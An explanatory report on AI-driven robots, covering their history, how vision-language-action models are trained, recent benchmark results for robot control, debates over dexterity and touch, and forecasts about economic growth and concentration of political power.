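# AI-driven robots beyond the factory: how fast they could spread and what economic and political power could follow

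## What are AI-driven robots, and what is predicted of them?

A robot is a machine that moves itself or handles objects with some independence from a human operator. Factories have used robots since 1961, mostly arms that repeat motions an engineer programmed for one job. In an AI-driven robot, a trained AI model works out the motions from the robot's sensor readings and often an instruction in ordinary language. Some researchers and company heads expect these robots to move out of the factory soon, spread in enormous numbers, and become a dominant force in the economy and then a source of political power. Others think the move out of the factory will take decades, or accept that the robots will come but doubt that economic growth will follow.

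### Sensors, controller and actuators

*Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles objects or positions them. Autonomy here means only that the machine carries out its task based on its own state and sensor readings, without a person stepping in. An actuator is a part that turns energy into motion or force, such as the motor in a robot's joint. The controller is the hardware and software that connects the sensors to the actuators.

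*MH-1, a computer-operated mechanical hand* (Ernst, 1962), a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a machine that shows these parts working together. Ernst had it running in 1961. Seven motors moved the arm and hand, touch sensors covered the hand, and a gauge on each joint gave its position. A computer, the TX-0, read the sensors and drove the motors. One program had the hand find a box on a table, grope for wooden blocks and drop them in the box, without being given the location of the box or the blocks. The hand searched until it hit something, and the computer stored the object's size and position. If the hand struck something unexpected, the computer looked through its program for a step that fitted the new situation. It went wrong about once for every five successes, typically by shoving the box away or knocking over a block. Ernst also saw a deeper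 limit, which was that the program could not have coped with a place where things move by themselves, because it treated every change on the table as a result of the hand's own actions.

Industry took a different route in the same year, when General Motors put the first Unimate, a 3,000-pound arm, to work on an assembly line in New Jersey. The arm unloaded a die-casting press, according to The Henry Ford's *Robot, First Unimate Robot Ever Installed on an Assembly Line, 1961*. Guinness World Records' *First industrial production robot* describes its hydraulic actuators and the magnetic drum that stored its tasks. It was a programmed factory arm in its basic form, repeating a stored sequence of motions for as long as the press kept delivering castings to the same spot.

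Giving such an arm a new job means writing and testing a new program, and often changing the gripper and surrounding equipment. With a robot run by a general AI model, developers hope the user will only have to change the instruction. The model is usually a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. A general-purpose robot is one that can take on many different tasks by following new instructions, without new engineering for each.

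AI-driven robots attract commercial interest because the same model could be reused across many machines. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) points out that improvements to traditional automation stayed local because each machine served one narrowly engineered workflow, whereas a better general model could improve many machines at once. Liu describes this as a potential benefit. Robots run by general models are mostly still in research, pilots or early commercial use. The evidence on large deployments comes almost entirely from conventional industrial arms, so the world's stock of industrial robots doesn't show that general-purpose robots have arrived.

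### Many shapes besides the human one

Embodied AI, the wider term, means an AI system that senses and acts on the physical world through a machine it controls. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) place it where classical robotics overlaps with AI agents, the software systems that pursue tasks with some independence. They admit the phrase is partly marketing, used to set recent products apart from older robots. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a safety laboratory for such machines, prefer "physical AI" and require only one actuator and a degree of autonomy. That definition covers drones, self-driving vehicles and whole automated production systems, as well as four-legged robots, wheeled warehouse carts and arms on mobile bases.

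Humanoids get most of the attention. The draft text of ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025) defines them as robots that have a body, head and limbs and that look and move like humans. Companies use the word more loosely, for almost any machine with two arms and a roughly human outline, whether it has legs or wheels. They argue that homes, tools and workplaces already fit the human body, so a machine with the same shape could do existing jobs without anyone redesigning the work.

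The predictions about growth do not depend on that argument, which is about convenience. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects an automated economy to use factory arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, and manipulators on many kinds of mobile bases. Tools would be bolted directly to the arms, without the handles a human worker would need. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a longer technical treatment of the same calculation, uses humanoids for its cost estimates only because they are easy to price. It notes that a driverless van makes more sense for deliveries than a humanoid driving an ordinary van.

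### Why robots stayed in factories

For about sixty years, nearly all commercially successful robots were arms like Unimate, and they stayed in factories. An arm that cannot see needs its parts to arrive in the same place and position every time, which is possible in a factory but not in a kitchen or on a building site.

Binder observes that industrial arms have surpassed human precision and strength for over half a century, but because they "could neither see nor think", engineers had to program every motion in advance, at great expense. Long production runs spread that expense over many parts. If a program costs $50,000 to write and test, it adds five cents to the cost of each part in a run of a million, but $500 in a run of a hundred. Most work outside factories involves small runs or one-off tasks.

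Safety also held robots back. A strong robot arm that does not detect people in its path needs a fence around it, which rules out most of the places where people live and work. Alt and colleagues report that most jobs in which a robot must touch things still require a fence or similar equipment, because current standards are meant to prevent collisions above a dangerous force.

Some robots did come into use outside factories. Robot vacuum cleaners reached ordinary homes by doing one simple job. Teleoperated robots, which a person controls from a distance, have done much more skilled work. Binder recounts that remote manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and that operators have since used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Because teleoperation saved no labour, it was worthwhile only where a person could not be present.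 Binder concludes from this record that the real obstacle was always competent control, not hardware. The record supports him for tasks that a crude hand and a patient operator can manage, but it is weaker evidence for work that depends on fine touch, where the roboticist Rodney Brooks disagrees with him.

Humanoid robots are nearly as old as factory arms. Waseda University's *WABOT* dates the first full-scale humanoid, WABOT-1, to a project in Tokyo from 1970 to 1973. It walked, gripped and carried objects using touch sensors, and held simple conversations in Japanese. Its builders said it had the mental faculties of an eighteen-month-old child. They had started from a forecast that robots would spread from manufacturing into services in the twenty-first century and would need human form and abilities to do so. Humanoid companies now make a similar case to investors. The next model, finished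 in 1984, read sheet music and played the electronic organ. The university described it as a specialist, unlike the versatile WABOT-1. Honda's ASIMO followed in 2000 and Boston Dynamics' Atlas in 2013.

The expectation that machines will do all the work is older than the machines. A factory manager promises it in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *Rossum's Universal Robots*, which introduced the word "robot". Half a century of premature forecasts is a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't settle whether current forecasts are wrong, because the controller, the part that used to be missing, has changed the most in recent years.

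### The prediction as five claims

People who talk about a coming robot economy often run several predictions together. It helps to write them out.

1. Robots become capable of useful work at many tasks outside controlled sites.
2. Manufacturers can build them in vast numbers.
3. Their labour then makes the economy grow much faster than it ever has.
4. Ownership of the robots concentrates in a few companies or states.
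5. Control of the robots yields political power, over rival states or over a state's own citizens.

Each of these claims can come true while the next one fails, so all five together can be unlikely even if each one seems likely given those before it. For illustration, if each claim had a 70 per cent chance of being true, given that the ones before it were, all five together would have about a 17 per cent chance.

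Company heads mainly predict that humanoids will be highly capable and mass-produced. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid named Optimus, has called humanoids "probably the world's biggest product". The chief executive of Figure, another humanoid maker, sees a choice between millions of kinds of robot for separate tasks and a single humanoid for all of them. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks quotes both and calls the idea that humanoids will match people at manual work within decades "pure fantasy thinking", mainly because he doubts that a robot can learn to use its hands from video without a rich sense of touch. All three have a commercial interest in the question. Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he complains that investors ask him why he bothers. Even if Brooks is wrong about hands, capable robots will not necessarily be made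 in large numbers. Remote-controlled surgical robots do highly skilled work outside factories, but no company makes millions of them.

Building many robots would not guarantee rapid economic growth. The world builds cars in huge quantities without explosive growth, because people still have to do nearly everything else. Jones and Tonetti, two economists who model automation, expect growth to speed up only slowly because of what they call "weak links". When tasks depend on one another, the ones people still perform limit total output, however cheap the automated ones become. Daron Acemoglu, another economist, also expects modest gains from AI. But Binder argues that an economy able to manufacture its own workers would grow at an unprecedented pace, and Davidson and Hadshar reached a similar estimate in 2025.

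Fast growth could enrich a great many people, but whether it does depends on who owns the machines and on taxes, competition law and how widely shares are held, none of which engineering determines. Perlo and colleagues expect embodied AI to widen inequality, since owners of robot fleets would gain an advantage that other people could get only by renting. Liu suggests that control could become concentrated even without explosive growth. A handful of firms could control the computing power, the models and the robot platforms while thousands of small businesses operate the robots, and regulators who looked at those businesses one at a time would miss the control held by the few firms supplying them.

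Someone who gets rich from robots would not automatically gain power over the state, because in a country with working courts, contested elections and an army of citizens, all three would still constrain them. Binder thinks automation would weaken those checks, because governments have long depended on their people as taxpayers and soldiers, and an automated state would depend on them much less. Alt and colleagues argue that a coup has always needed many soldiers to cooperate, but with an automated force it would need only a few people at the top.

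The coup argument also shows that the five claims do not each depend on the one before. A government with enough armed drones could acquire dangerous power over its citizens even if the economy grew at two per cent a year and humanoid robots still could not fold a shirt. The 17 per cent above is therefore the chance that all five claims are true, and some of the worst outcomes could happen even if some of the claims are false. This is one reason people who disagree about growth can agree that institutions are unprepared. Perlo and colleagues find that existing rules for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles leave large gaps. Liu uses the term "governance lag" for the delay between a change in how robots are deployed and an effective response by public institutions.

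### How much rests on AGI

Many arguments for the later claims, and nearly all arguments for explosive growth, assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost. Binder wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to AGI and that nobody knew whether it would come in 2030 or 2050.

AGI has two roles in Binder's argument. First, it makes capable robots possible. An AI that can do every job a person can do remotely must already handle real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction, because some remote jobs, such as mechanical engineering and animation, require them. These are the skills needed to run a machine, so the AI lacks only actuators. Second, AGI removes all human labour from production, including the production of more robots, which allows growth to compound. Trammell and Korinek (2023) cover this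 second step in their survey of economic theory, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. They find that fully automating production would sharply raise growth and lower labour's share of income. Like Binder's, their result is conditional on full automation, and it does not estimate how likely that is.

Alt and colleagues are sceptical of the first step, at least in the popular form in which a superintelligent language model simply solves robotics. They argue that acting in the world takes many physical and cognitive abilities, and that models trained on text and images still lack some of them, such as spatial reasoning and intuitive physics. They expect a transition in which models learn these abilities from real deployments. The objection only partly applies to Binder's definition of AGI, since a system without spatial reasoning could not do every remote job and so would not count. Including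 more physical skill in the definition makes the step from AGI to robots more plausible, but it also means AGI is likely to be further off.

The same assumption explains much of the disagreement with economists. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, forecasts of slow growth amount to predicting that full automation will not happen, which "is a claim about technology rather than economics". That seems right about forecasts that assume AI will stay near its present abilities, but it is less fair to Jones and Tonetti, who allow for extensive automation and still find that the remaining human tasks matter.

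Binder's predicted robots would use an AI that does not yet exist. Musk and the head of Figure argue instead that present methods, given enough data and money, will produce a robot worth buying within a few years. Poor results from today's humanoids therefore count directly against their timetable, but only weakly against Binder's prediction.

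## What can robots run by general AI models do today?

Robots that run on general AI models can now fold shirts, tidy an unfamiliar living room and put objects where a person asks, but they often fail, and most are slow. Some developers train a vision-language-action model (VLA) on recordings of robots and people moving. Others connect a robot to a general language model, the kind that writes software and answers questions. VLAs looked clearly ahead until September 2026, but language models now lead some rankings.

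### Training and running a VLA

Developers usually build a VLA from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text, much of it from the web. Such a network can already pick out a spoon in a photograph, so the robot recordings mainly have to teach it how to move. Google announced the first VLA, RT-2, in July 2023. Its researchers had trained a vision-language model further on 130,000 robot demonstrations (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). RT-2 responded to a camera image and an instruction with numbers for the gripper's position and rotation. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, compares RT-2 to GPT-3, the language model that showed researchers in 2020 what was coming, two years before ChatGPT. But RT-2 was too slow for much real work. The largest version needed four AI chips outside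 the robot and produced only one to three commands a second.

Newer VLAs can be much smaller, and they predict a sequence of movements at once. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence with about five billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Four billion of them belong to a vision-language model that processes the images and the instruction. A smaller network, the "action expert", generates the movements.

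While the robot works, the model receives up to four camera views, some frames from the preceding seconds, the joint positions and the instruction. It outputs an "action chunk" of 50 commands, which is one second of movement on a robot that takes 50 commands a second. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 before the model predicts a new chunk from fresh images, so the robot can adjust its movement two or three times a second. An ordinary motor controller turns each command into force at the joints. Because prediction takes time, the developers simulate delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training so that each new chunk joins smoothly onto the last.

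Much of the training data comes from teleoperation. At every moment in a recording, the developers have what the cameras saw, what the instruction was and what the operator did next. Training adjusts the parameters to make the operator's next movements as probable as possible. In symbols, it raises the average of

log π(a | o, C)

where π is the probability that the model assigns, a is the next chunk of commands, o is the recent observations and C is the instruction with any other context. The action expert does this approximately, by learning to turn random numbers into a plausible chunk in a few steps of refinement. The method suits movement because there are often several good ways to do a thing. A network that learned the average of a grasp from the left and a grasp from the right might close its gripper on nothing.

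Demonstrations also vary in quality, and a network that imitates all of them equally will copy the clumsy ones too. Ai and colleagues labelled their recordings with the speed, a quality score from one to five and any mistakes. When the robot is put to work, the prompt specifies quality five, a fast time and no mistakes. They tested the labels by training eight models on laundry recordings, starting with the best 30 per cent and adding progressively worse ones. Models trained with labels kept improving as the data grew, even though its average quality fell, while those trained without labels could get worse. Labelling therefore makes a robot company's many failed attempts useful for training.

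Teleoperation is expensive because each hour of data takes an hour of somebody's time at the controls. Video of people doing chores is much easier to get. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a partnership with Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 homes, to build a large dataset of human behaviour, and reports that robots learned to navigate cluttered rooms from first-person human video alone. Figure's collection, now called Index, grows by about 35 minutes of footage every second, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* from the Chinese outlet 腾讯科技. That is equivalent to about 2,100 people recording around the clock. Roboticists disagree about how much of a hand's skill robots can learn from video, which doesn't record touch.

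Figure also divides control into layers. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes training the lowest layer entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 virtual environments at once. The layer above uses input from cameras in the head and palms, touch sensors in the fingertips and the state of the whole body to set the joints from the legs to the individual fingers.

In the last stage, developers correct the model by trial. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes very different customers using the same loop. They collect demonstrations, train a model, run it on the robot and use the failures to decide what to record next. One of them, Almond, spent four days on this loop teaching its two-armed robot to smooth the rough edges off spacers that go into the robot itself. Developers can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model improves through practice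 as software rewards it for success. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 partly on recordings of an earlier model practising this way. The general model roughly matched separate specialist models at making espresso, and got through more laundry and more cardboard boxes per hour.

### New homes and new robots

A robot that works only in the rooms where its developer recorded data is of little use to anyone else. In September 2026 Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and tested its humanoid there, running a new model called Helix 2.5, on tidying living rooms, making beds and folding towels. According to 腾讯科技, the robot passed the tidying test only if it put away all 13 to 15 toys, and a trial counted as a failure if a person stepped in for safety. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the robot completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56 per cent, under blind scoring. A second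 model with the same design and the same recordings of the three chores, but without the Index data, completed 9 per cent.

Figure had already trained the robot on all three chores elsewhere, so the test shows that it can do a familiar chore in a new home with new objects, but not that it could take up a new chore there. The model that scored 9 per cent, against 56 per cent for the one trained on human video, had no pretraining at all. Most VLAs, including Figure's previous Helix 02, start from a vision-language model. The experiment therefore shows that pretraining on human video is far better than none, but a comparison with ordinary web pretraining would have been more informative. The closest evidence is Figure's finding that Helix 2.5, with half as much chore data, did as well across the 30 homes as Helix 02 had done at one site where Figure had collected data beforehand. Figure ran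 the whole test itself, and it cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*).

Ai and colleagues at Physical Intelligence tested whether their model π0.7 could transfer a skill from one robot to another. Most of its folding data came from small, light arms that are easy to teleoperate. The researchers ran the model on a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer and much heavier. They had collected no laundry data on these arms, but the model folded shirts successfully 80 per cent of the time. It reached straight down for the cloth, which suited the larger machine better than the technique operators had often used on the light arms, where they tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting.

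For comparison, the researchers asked ten of their most experienced teleoperators to fold shirts with the UR5e, which none of them had tried before. They succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time. This is a fair test of transfer because the model was also new to folding shirts with that robot, though people using their own hands would hardly ever fail. With this kind of transfer, a company could record a skill on cheap arms and use it on industrial ones, where demonstrations cost much more.

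Entirely new chores are harder. When the researchers simply asked π0.7 to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, it failed, but a person could talk it through the job with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". Without recording any new movements, the researchers used those sessions to train a second model to give the instructions, and the robot then did about as well without the human coach. Overall, Ai and colleagues report success rates above 90 per cent on many familiar tasks and of 60 to 80 per cent on unfamiliar ones. They say they can't be certain which tasks are unfamiliar, since a dataset of that size may contain something similar under another label.

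### Language models at the controls

Google researchers tried using language models as planners before they had vision-language-action models (VLAs). Their 2022 system, SayCan, could plan the steps for cleaning up a spill, such as getting a rag and going to the spill, but separate software had to produce every movement, which proved harder than planning.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026), a study from Anthropic, compared several ways of giving a language model more direct control of a robot. The model could set motor forces or gripper movements, write a control program, train a new controller by reinforcement learning, or give high-level orders to a pre-trained controller. Setting the joints directly mostly failed. Legged robots need about 83 commands a second to balance in real time, but the language models took 2.5 to 5 seconds to produce one, so the researchers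 paused the simulation while the model computed. Even then, no model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. With a simulated kitchen arm, the best model completed 5.5 per cent of tasks. Language models did much better when they supervised a vision-language-action model (VLA), but the pair still did worse than the VLA alone, except on some tasks the VLA could not do by itself.

Those results went out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and within days people were using it to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with an arm that costs about $150. Astra looks at the camera images and specifies where the gripper should go, and conventional software works out the joint angles. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, reports a test in which Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece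 into its slot in only two of 20. Ernst's hand could already handle blocks in 1961, though only with a program for that one job. Fitting the puzzle piece is harder because the last few millimetres depend on contact and force, which a camera barely shows.

Other tests also found mixed results. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, written for the data company Toloka, Toropov (2026) found that Astra succeeded 90 per cent of the time at selecting objects with a real two-armed robot, against 30 per cent for conventional control software. But Astra succeeded only 25 per cent of the time on an easier version of the task when it had to choose from a menu of ready-made motions. This is a little surprising, because Berman and colleagues had found that language models did better when other software handled the details. Perhaps ready-made motions help only if one of them fits the object.

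In October, the operators of a simulated competition called RoboColiseum gave four leading language models the same control software and the same tasks. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that the language models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and at spatial understanding. At general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring, all four lost to a specialised model named Paimon. One language model identified a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. After someone added a hint to hold the handles, the robot picked up the pot with both hands.

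Researchers disagree about how much of a robot's control large models will take over. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model could eventually handle both the reasoning and the movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubted that Astra would take over, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes. Astra is also too large to run on board a robot, so a robot that depended on it would need a smaller local model in case the connection dropped. For now, roboticists will probably compromise by using models like Astra to build simulations and generate training data for smaller, faster models.

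### What the rankings measure

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested how well language models could control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. The company, which tests AI models independently of their makers, ran the test in November, after having language models control physical robot arms in October. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, so it could score up to 100 full successes.

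GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, scored 61, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 43. Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. A VLA can fold laundry on a real table. The language models did best on tasks where the hard part was working out an answer, and worst at grasping and placing awkward objects.

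Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many benchmarks into one ranking, the Robot Intelligence Index. Playground sells evaluations to developers of robot models, so it benefits from interest in benchmarks. In late November, language models ranked first and second in the index, ahead of every specialised robot model.

The index works much like a chess rating. It estimates the odds that one model will outscore another on the same benchmark, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. For a lead of d points,

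odds = 10^(d/400)

GPT-6.2 Astra has a rating of 2051. π0, an early Physical Intelligence model that led in October 2024, has about 1250. The difference of roughly 800 points makes GPT-6.2 Astra the favorite over π0 by about 100 to one. For most of the two years since October 2024, the leading model's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months, but since September they have doubled about every five weeks.

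These odds show which model is likely to score higher, not how high it scores, so they don't show that robots became twice as useful every five weeks. A model that completed 12 per cent of tasks on every benchmark would win every comparison with one that completed 10 per cent, but it would still fail too often to be useful in a kitchen. Playground's count of tasks is easier to interpret. On five benchmarks that it has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent over a year, and then to 43 per cent in the following three months. Progress on this measure accelerated, though less dramatically than the odds, and the best model still falls below the 80 per cent threshold on most tasks.

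The cause of the recent gain is uncertain. A language model usually controls a robot by writing code, and Playground found that among 21 models, the better coders were generally better at controlling robots. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra's robot-control rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores would predict, and Claude Fable 5.2's is 190 points higher. Playground suspects that the companies have begun training models specifically to control robots, but says its results cannot settle the question. Some other new models, such as Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, show no such jump. Much of the recent gain came from two releases eight days apart, which is a weak basis for projecting a trend through next year.

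### From a successful trial to unattended work

Most chores have many steps, so small failure rates compound. Suppose a chore has ten steps and the robot succeeds at each one 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It would finish the chore about 60 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of ten). To finish 95 per cent of the time, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.5 per cent of the time. By the same arithmetic, Figure's result looks better when measured per toy, because a robot with a 56 per cent chance of putting away all 14 toys would succeed with each one about 96 per cent of the time.

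Recovering from errors can matter more than avoiding them. If the robot in the ten-step example notices each failure and gets one more try with the same odds, its success rate per step rises to 99.75 per cent and it completes the whole chore about 98 per cent of the time. Helix 2.5 shows some of this ability. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a Figure video in which it missed an object, changed its angle and tried again. But a second try helps only if the robot does something different and the first try did no damage, such as breaking a plate. In the RoboColiseum tests, Astra placed a block correctly in all four layouts when it had a record of its earlier actions. Without that record it failed in two, repeating the same unsuccessful movement while already holding the block.

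The two routes differ greatly in speed. Helix 2.5 tidied a room in about a minute and a half in one video, but took more than five minutes to fold four towels. Language models are slower still. In one RoboColiseum experiment on following instructions, the average run took 32.5 minutes with the full control software, and 58 minutes when the model received no feedback on how far its movements had strayed from the plan. That might be tolerable for an overnight laboratory job, but it would be too slow for tasks that need quick reactions, such as catching a falling cup.

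The cost of a completed task depends heavily on how often the robot fails. Toropov paid about $5 for each attempt with Astra. On the hardest real-robot tasks in RoboDojo-RC, one of the benchmarks in Playground's index, the best language model finishes about one task in ten, and each completed task costs about $115 and takes 30 minutes. A single attempt works out to about three minutes and $11.50, so most of the $115 pays for failed attempts. If nine attempts in ten succeeded, a completed task would cost about $12 or $13, even if computing prices didn't fall. Playground uses this reasoning to forecast a cost of about $12 within a year. The forecast assumes that the pace of improvement since September continues. At the slower pace of the past two years, the model would finish only about a quarter of those tasks.

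Benchmarks also tend to leave out human help. People arranged the objects before each of Figure's trials, and in the tidying video a person handed the robot its basket. 1X, a rival, is taking orders for a home robot whose owners can book a remote expert to supervise chores it can't manage alone. The helper's time adds to the cost of the chore. If a helper takes as long to rescue a failed chore as the robot takes to do one, a fleet that succeeds 56 per cent of the time needs nearly one helper for every two robots. At 98 per cent, one helper could look after about fifty robots.

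## Can robots gain human dexterity and move safely among people?

Humanoids have become fast and agile, but their hands lag far behind. Fung's *Humanoid robots may be able to sprint and box* reports that one named Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. In Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg says that humanoids still can't tie a sneaker or chop vegetables. Rodney Brooks argues that present training methods will not fix this. He also warns that full-size walking robots are dangerous to stand near, which would keep them away from people even with perfect hands.

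### Why Brooks thinks video is not enough

In September 2025, Brooks began his case with machine learning's successes in transcribing speech, labelling images and producing text. In each, a network learned the whole path from input to output from many examples. Robot companies hope that robots can learn dexterity the same way, from enough examples of hands at work.

Brooks replies that the inputs were never raw. Speech systems cut sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands, using techniques that grew out of telephone engineers' work on what a listener needs to hear. Image networks look for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, a design based on studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models receive text as words and parts of words from a vocabulary of about 50,000. People had long known how to record speech, pictures and writing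 for others to hear or see later, so engineers knew what information to keep. Nobody has an equivalent way to record touch and play it back.

Brooks says that human dexterity depends on touch. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, with about 1,000 at each fingertip, and sensors in the muscles and tendons register stretch and force. He describes a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

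Video of people doing chores doesn't record any of this, and most teleoperators feel little or nothing of what the robot touches. Brooks concludes that companies can't get dexterity by collecting more of the same data, which lacks the necessary information. He also doubts that they are teaching robots the right thing, because most systems learn to go straight from the current sensor readings to the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

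People's use of touch is weak evidence that robots need it. The woman with numb fingertips still lit the match, and she had just lost a sense she had relied on all her life. Someone who had never had it might have found a better technique. But she could still feel forces through her muscles, so we can't tell from the demonstration how she would have managed by sight alone.

A reader asked Brooks about a woman born without a sense of touch who works as a law clerk. He answered that her dexterity was far from what factory work or nursing requires, and that nobody without touch can reach into a bag and find the right object unseen. The bag example is convincing, but it leaves open how much manual work depends on touch in the same way. Another reason for caution is that most researchers had expected a machine to need some experience of the world before it could use language well, and Brooks admits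 that the success of language models made his head spin.

### Fifteen chores as a test

Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks at the warehouse-robot company Robust.AI, had just proposed a practical test. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* listed fifteen chores that he thought robots could not yet do with existing methods, and he demonstrated them himself. A robot had to work without human control and could take up to ten times as long as he did. The first team to show an uncut video at normal speed won the medal.

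Holson chose the chores to expose four weaknesses in training by demonstration: no force feedback at the wrist, little control of individual fingers, no sense of touch, and precision of only one to three centimetres. None of these weaknesses matters when folding a towel, which is why laundry videos looked so good. He expected the hardest chores to take a year or more, but robots did twelve of the fifteen chores within about three months. Physical Intelligence's robots did every chore in the table that has no note beside it.

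| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Go through a push door with a round knob (IHMC Robotics) | Go through a self-closing push door with a lever (unclaimed) | Go through a self-closing pull door with a lever |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | Hang a dress shirt, fix its inside-out sleeve and fasten a button (unclaimed) |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Use a key (in an easier version) |
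| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks (Sunday Robotics) | Use a dog-waste bag | Peel an orange without a tool (unclaimed) |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge | Clean peanut butter off its own gripper | Wash a greasy pan |

The unclaimed medals are those listed in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, the harder second round that Holson announced after Physical Intelligence's results. No robot had done the stricter form of the key task either, in which someone drops the keys into the robot's hand and it must use them with that hand alone.

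Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how its engineers took a general model already trained on many robot tasks and trained it further on each chore, usually with less than nine hours of new recordings. The robots succeeded 52 per cent of the time on average. An ordinary vision-language model with no earlier training on robot tasks failed every chore after the same further training. The robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve. The robot could peel the orange only with a metal tool, which was against the rules, so the company doesn't count that chore. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* credits the company with eleven chores, one too many under Holson's rules.

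When Holson visited, he learned that the robots had no force sensors. He told Scientific American that a wrist camera very close to the fingers shows how things squash and bend. When the robot spreads peanut butter, the camera captures the knife flexing and the bread giving way, and the model can infer the force from that. Holson had expected spreading and wiping to need force feedback, and keys and socks to need hands with many fingers. "I was wrong on all those counts," he wrote in a comment that appears in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*.

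Brooks was wrong about this too, at least for these chores. He had endorsed Holson's list of weaknesses and written that visual data alone "can't possibly be enough". But a camera can reveal force only where something visibly gives way. It can't see the bottom of a bag, and an egg hardly bends before it cracks. Brooks's main criticism was of the promise that a humanoid could take over a person's job, at a person's pace, with nothing around it changed. The results don't refute that criticism, because a robot with pincers that succeeds half the time, and may take ten times as long as a person, is still far from doing so.

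Some robots have become much faster and more reliable. In April 2026 the company Generalist introduced GEN-1, which averaged 99 per cent success on simple tasks such as packing phones, folding boxes and servicing robot vacuum cleaners, up from 64 per cent for its previous model. GEN-1 folded a box in about 12 seconds, against 34 for earlier models, and packed more than 1,800 blocks in a row without help. It needed only about an hour of robot data for each task. These results suggest that learned skills need not stay slow and unreliable. But Generalist says that other tasks it tried fell short, and repeating one job at the same bench is easier than doing hundreds of different jobs.

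Holson now thinks useful home robots are at least six years away, down from his earlier estimate of fifteen. He describes current robots as having "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer". He warns that a new table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robots he saw fail, and that each step towards wider use seems to take about ten times as much data. His second list includes catching a thrown egg, hammering in a nail, fitting a duvet cover and sorting a hand of cards without showing them to an opponent.

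### Controlling force as well as position

Most VLAs direct a robot from one position to the next. This causes trouble on contact, because a stiff arm that aims slightly wrong pushes very hard. Engineers have known a remedy for more than forty years, which Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) explains with a robot writing on a whiteboard. They program the arm to behave as if a spring and a shock absorber held it to its target. In one direction, the force is

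F = k(x₀ − x) − cv

where x₀ is the target position, x the actual position, v the speed, k the stiffness of the imaginary spring and c the strength of the shock absorber. Suppose the target is mistakenly one centimetre behind the surface of the board. With a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, the marker presses with 100 newtons, about the weight of a ten-kilogram sack, and the tip is ruined. At 100 newtons per metre it presses with one newton. The engineer makes the spring soft towards the board and stiff along it, so the letters still come out neatly.

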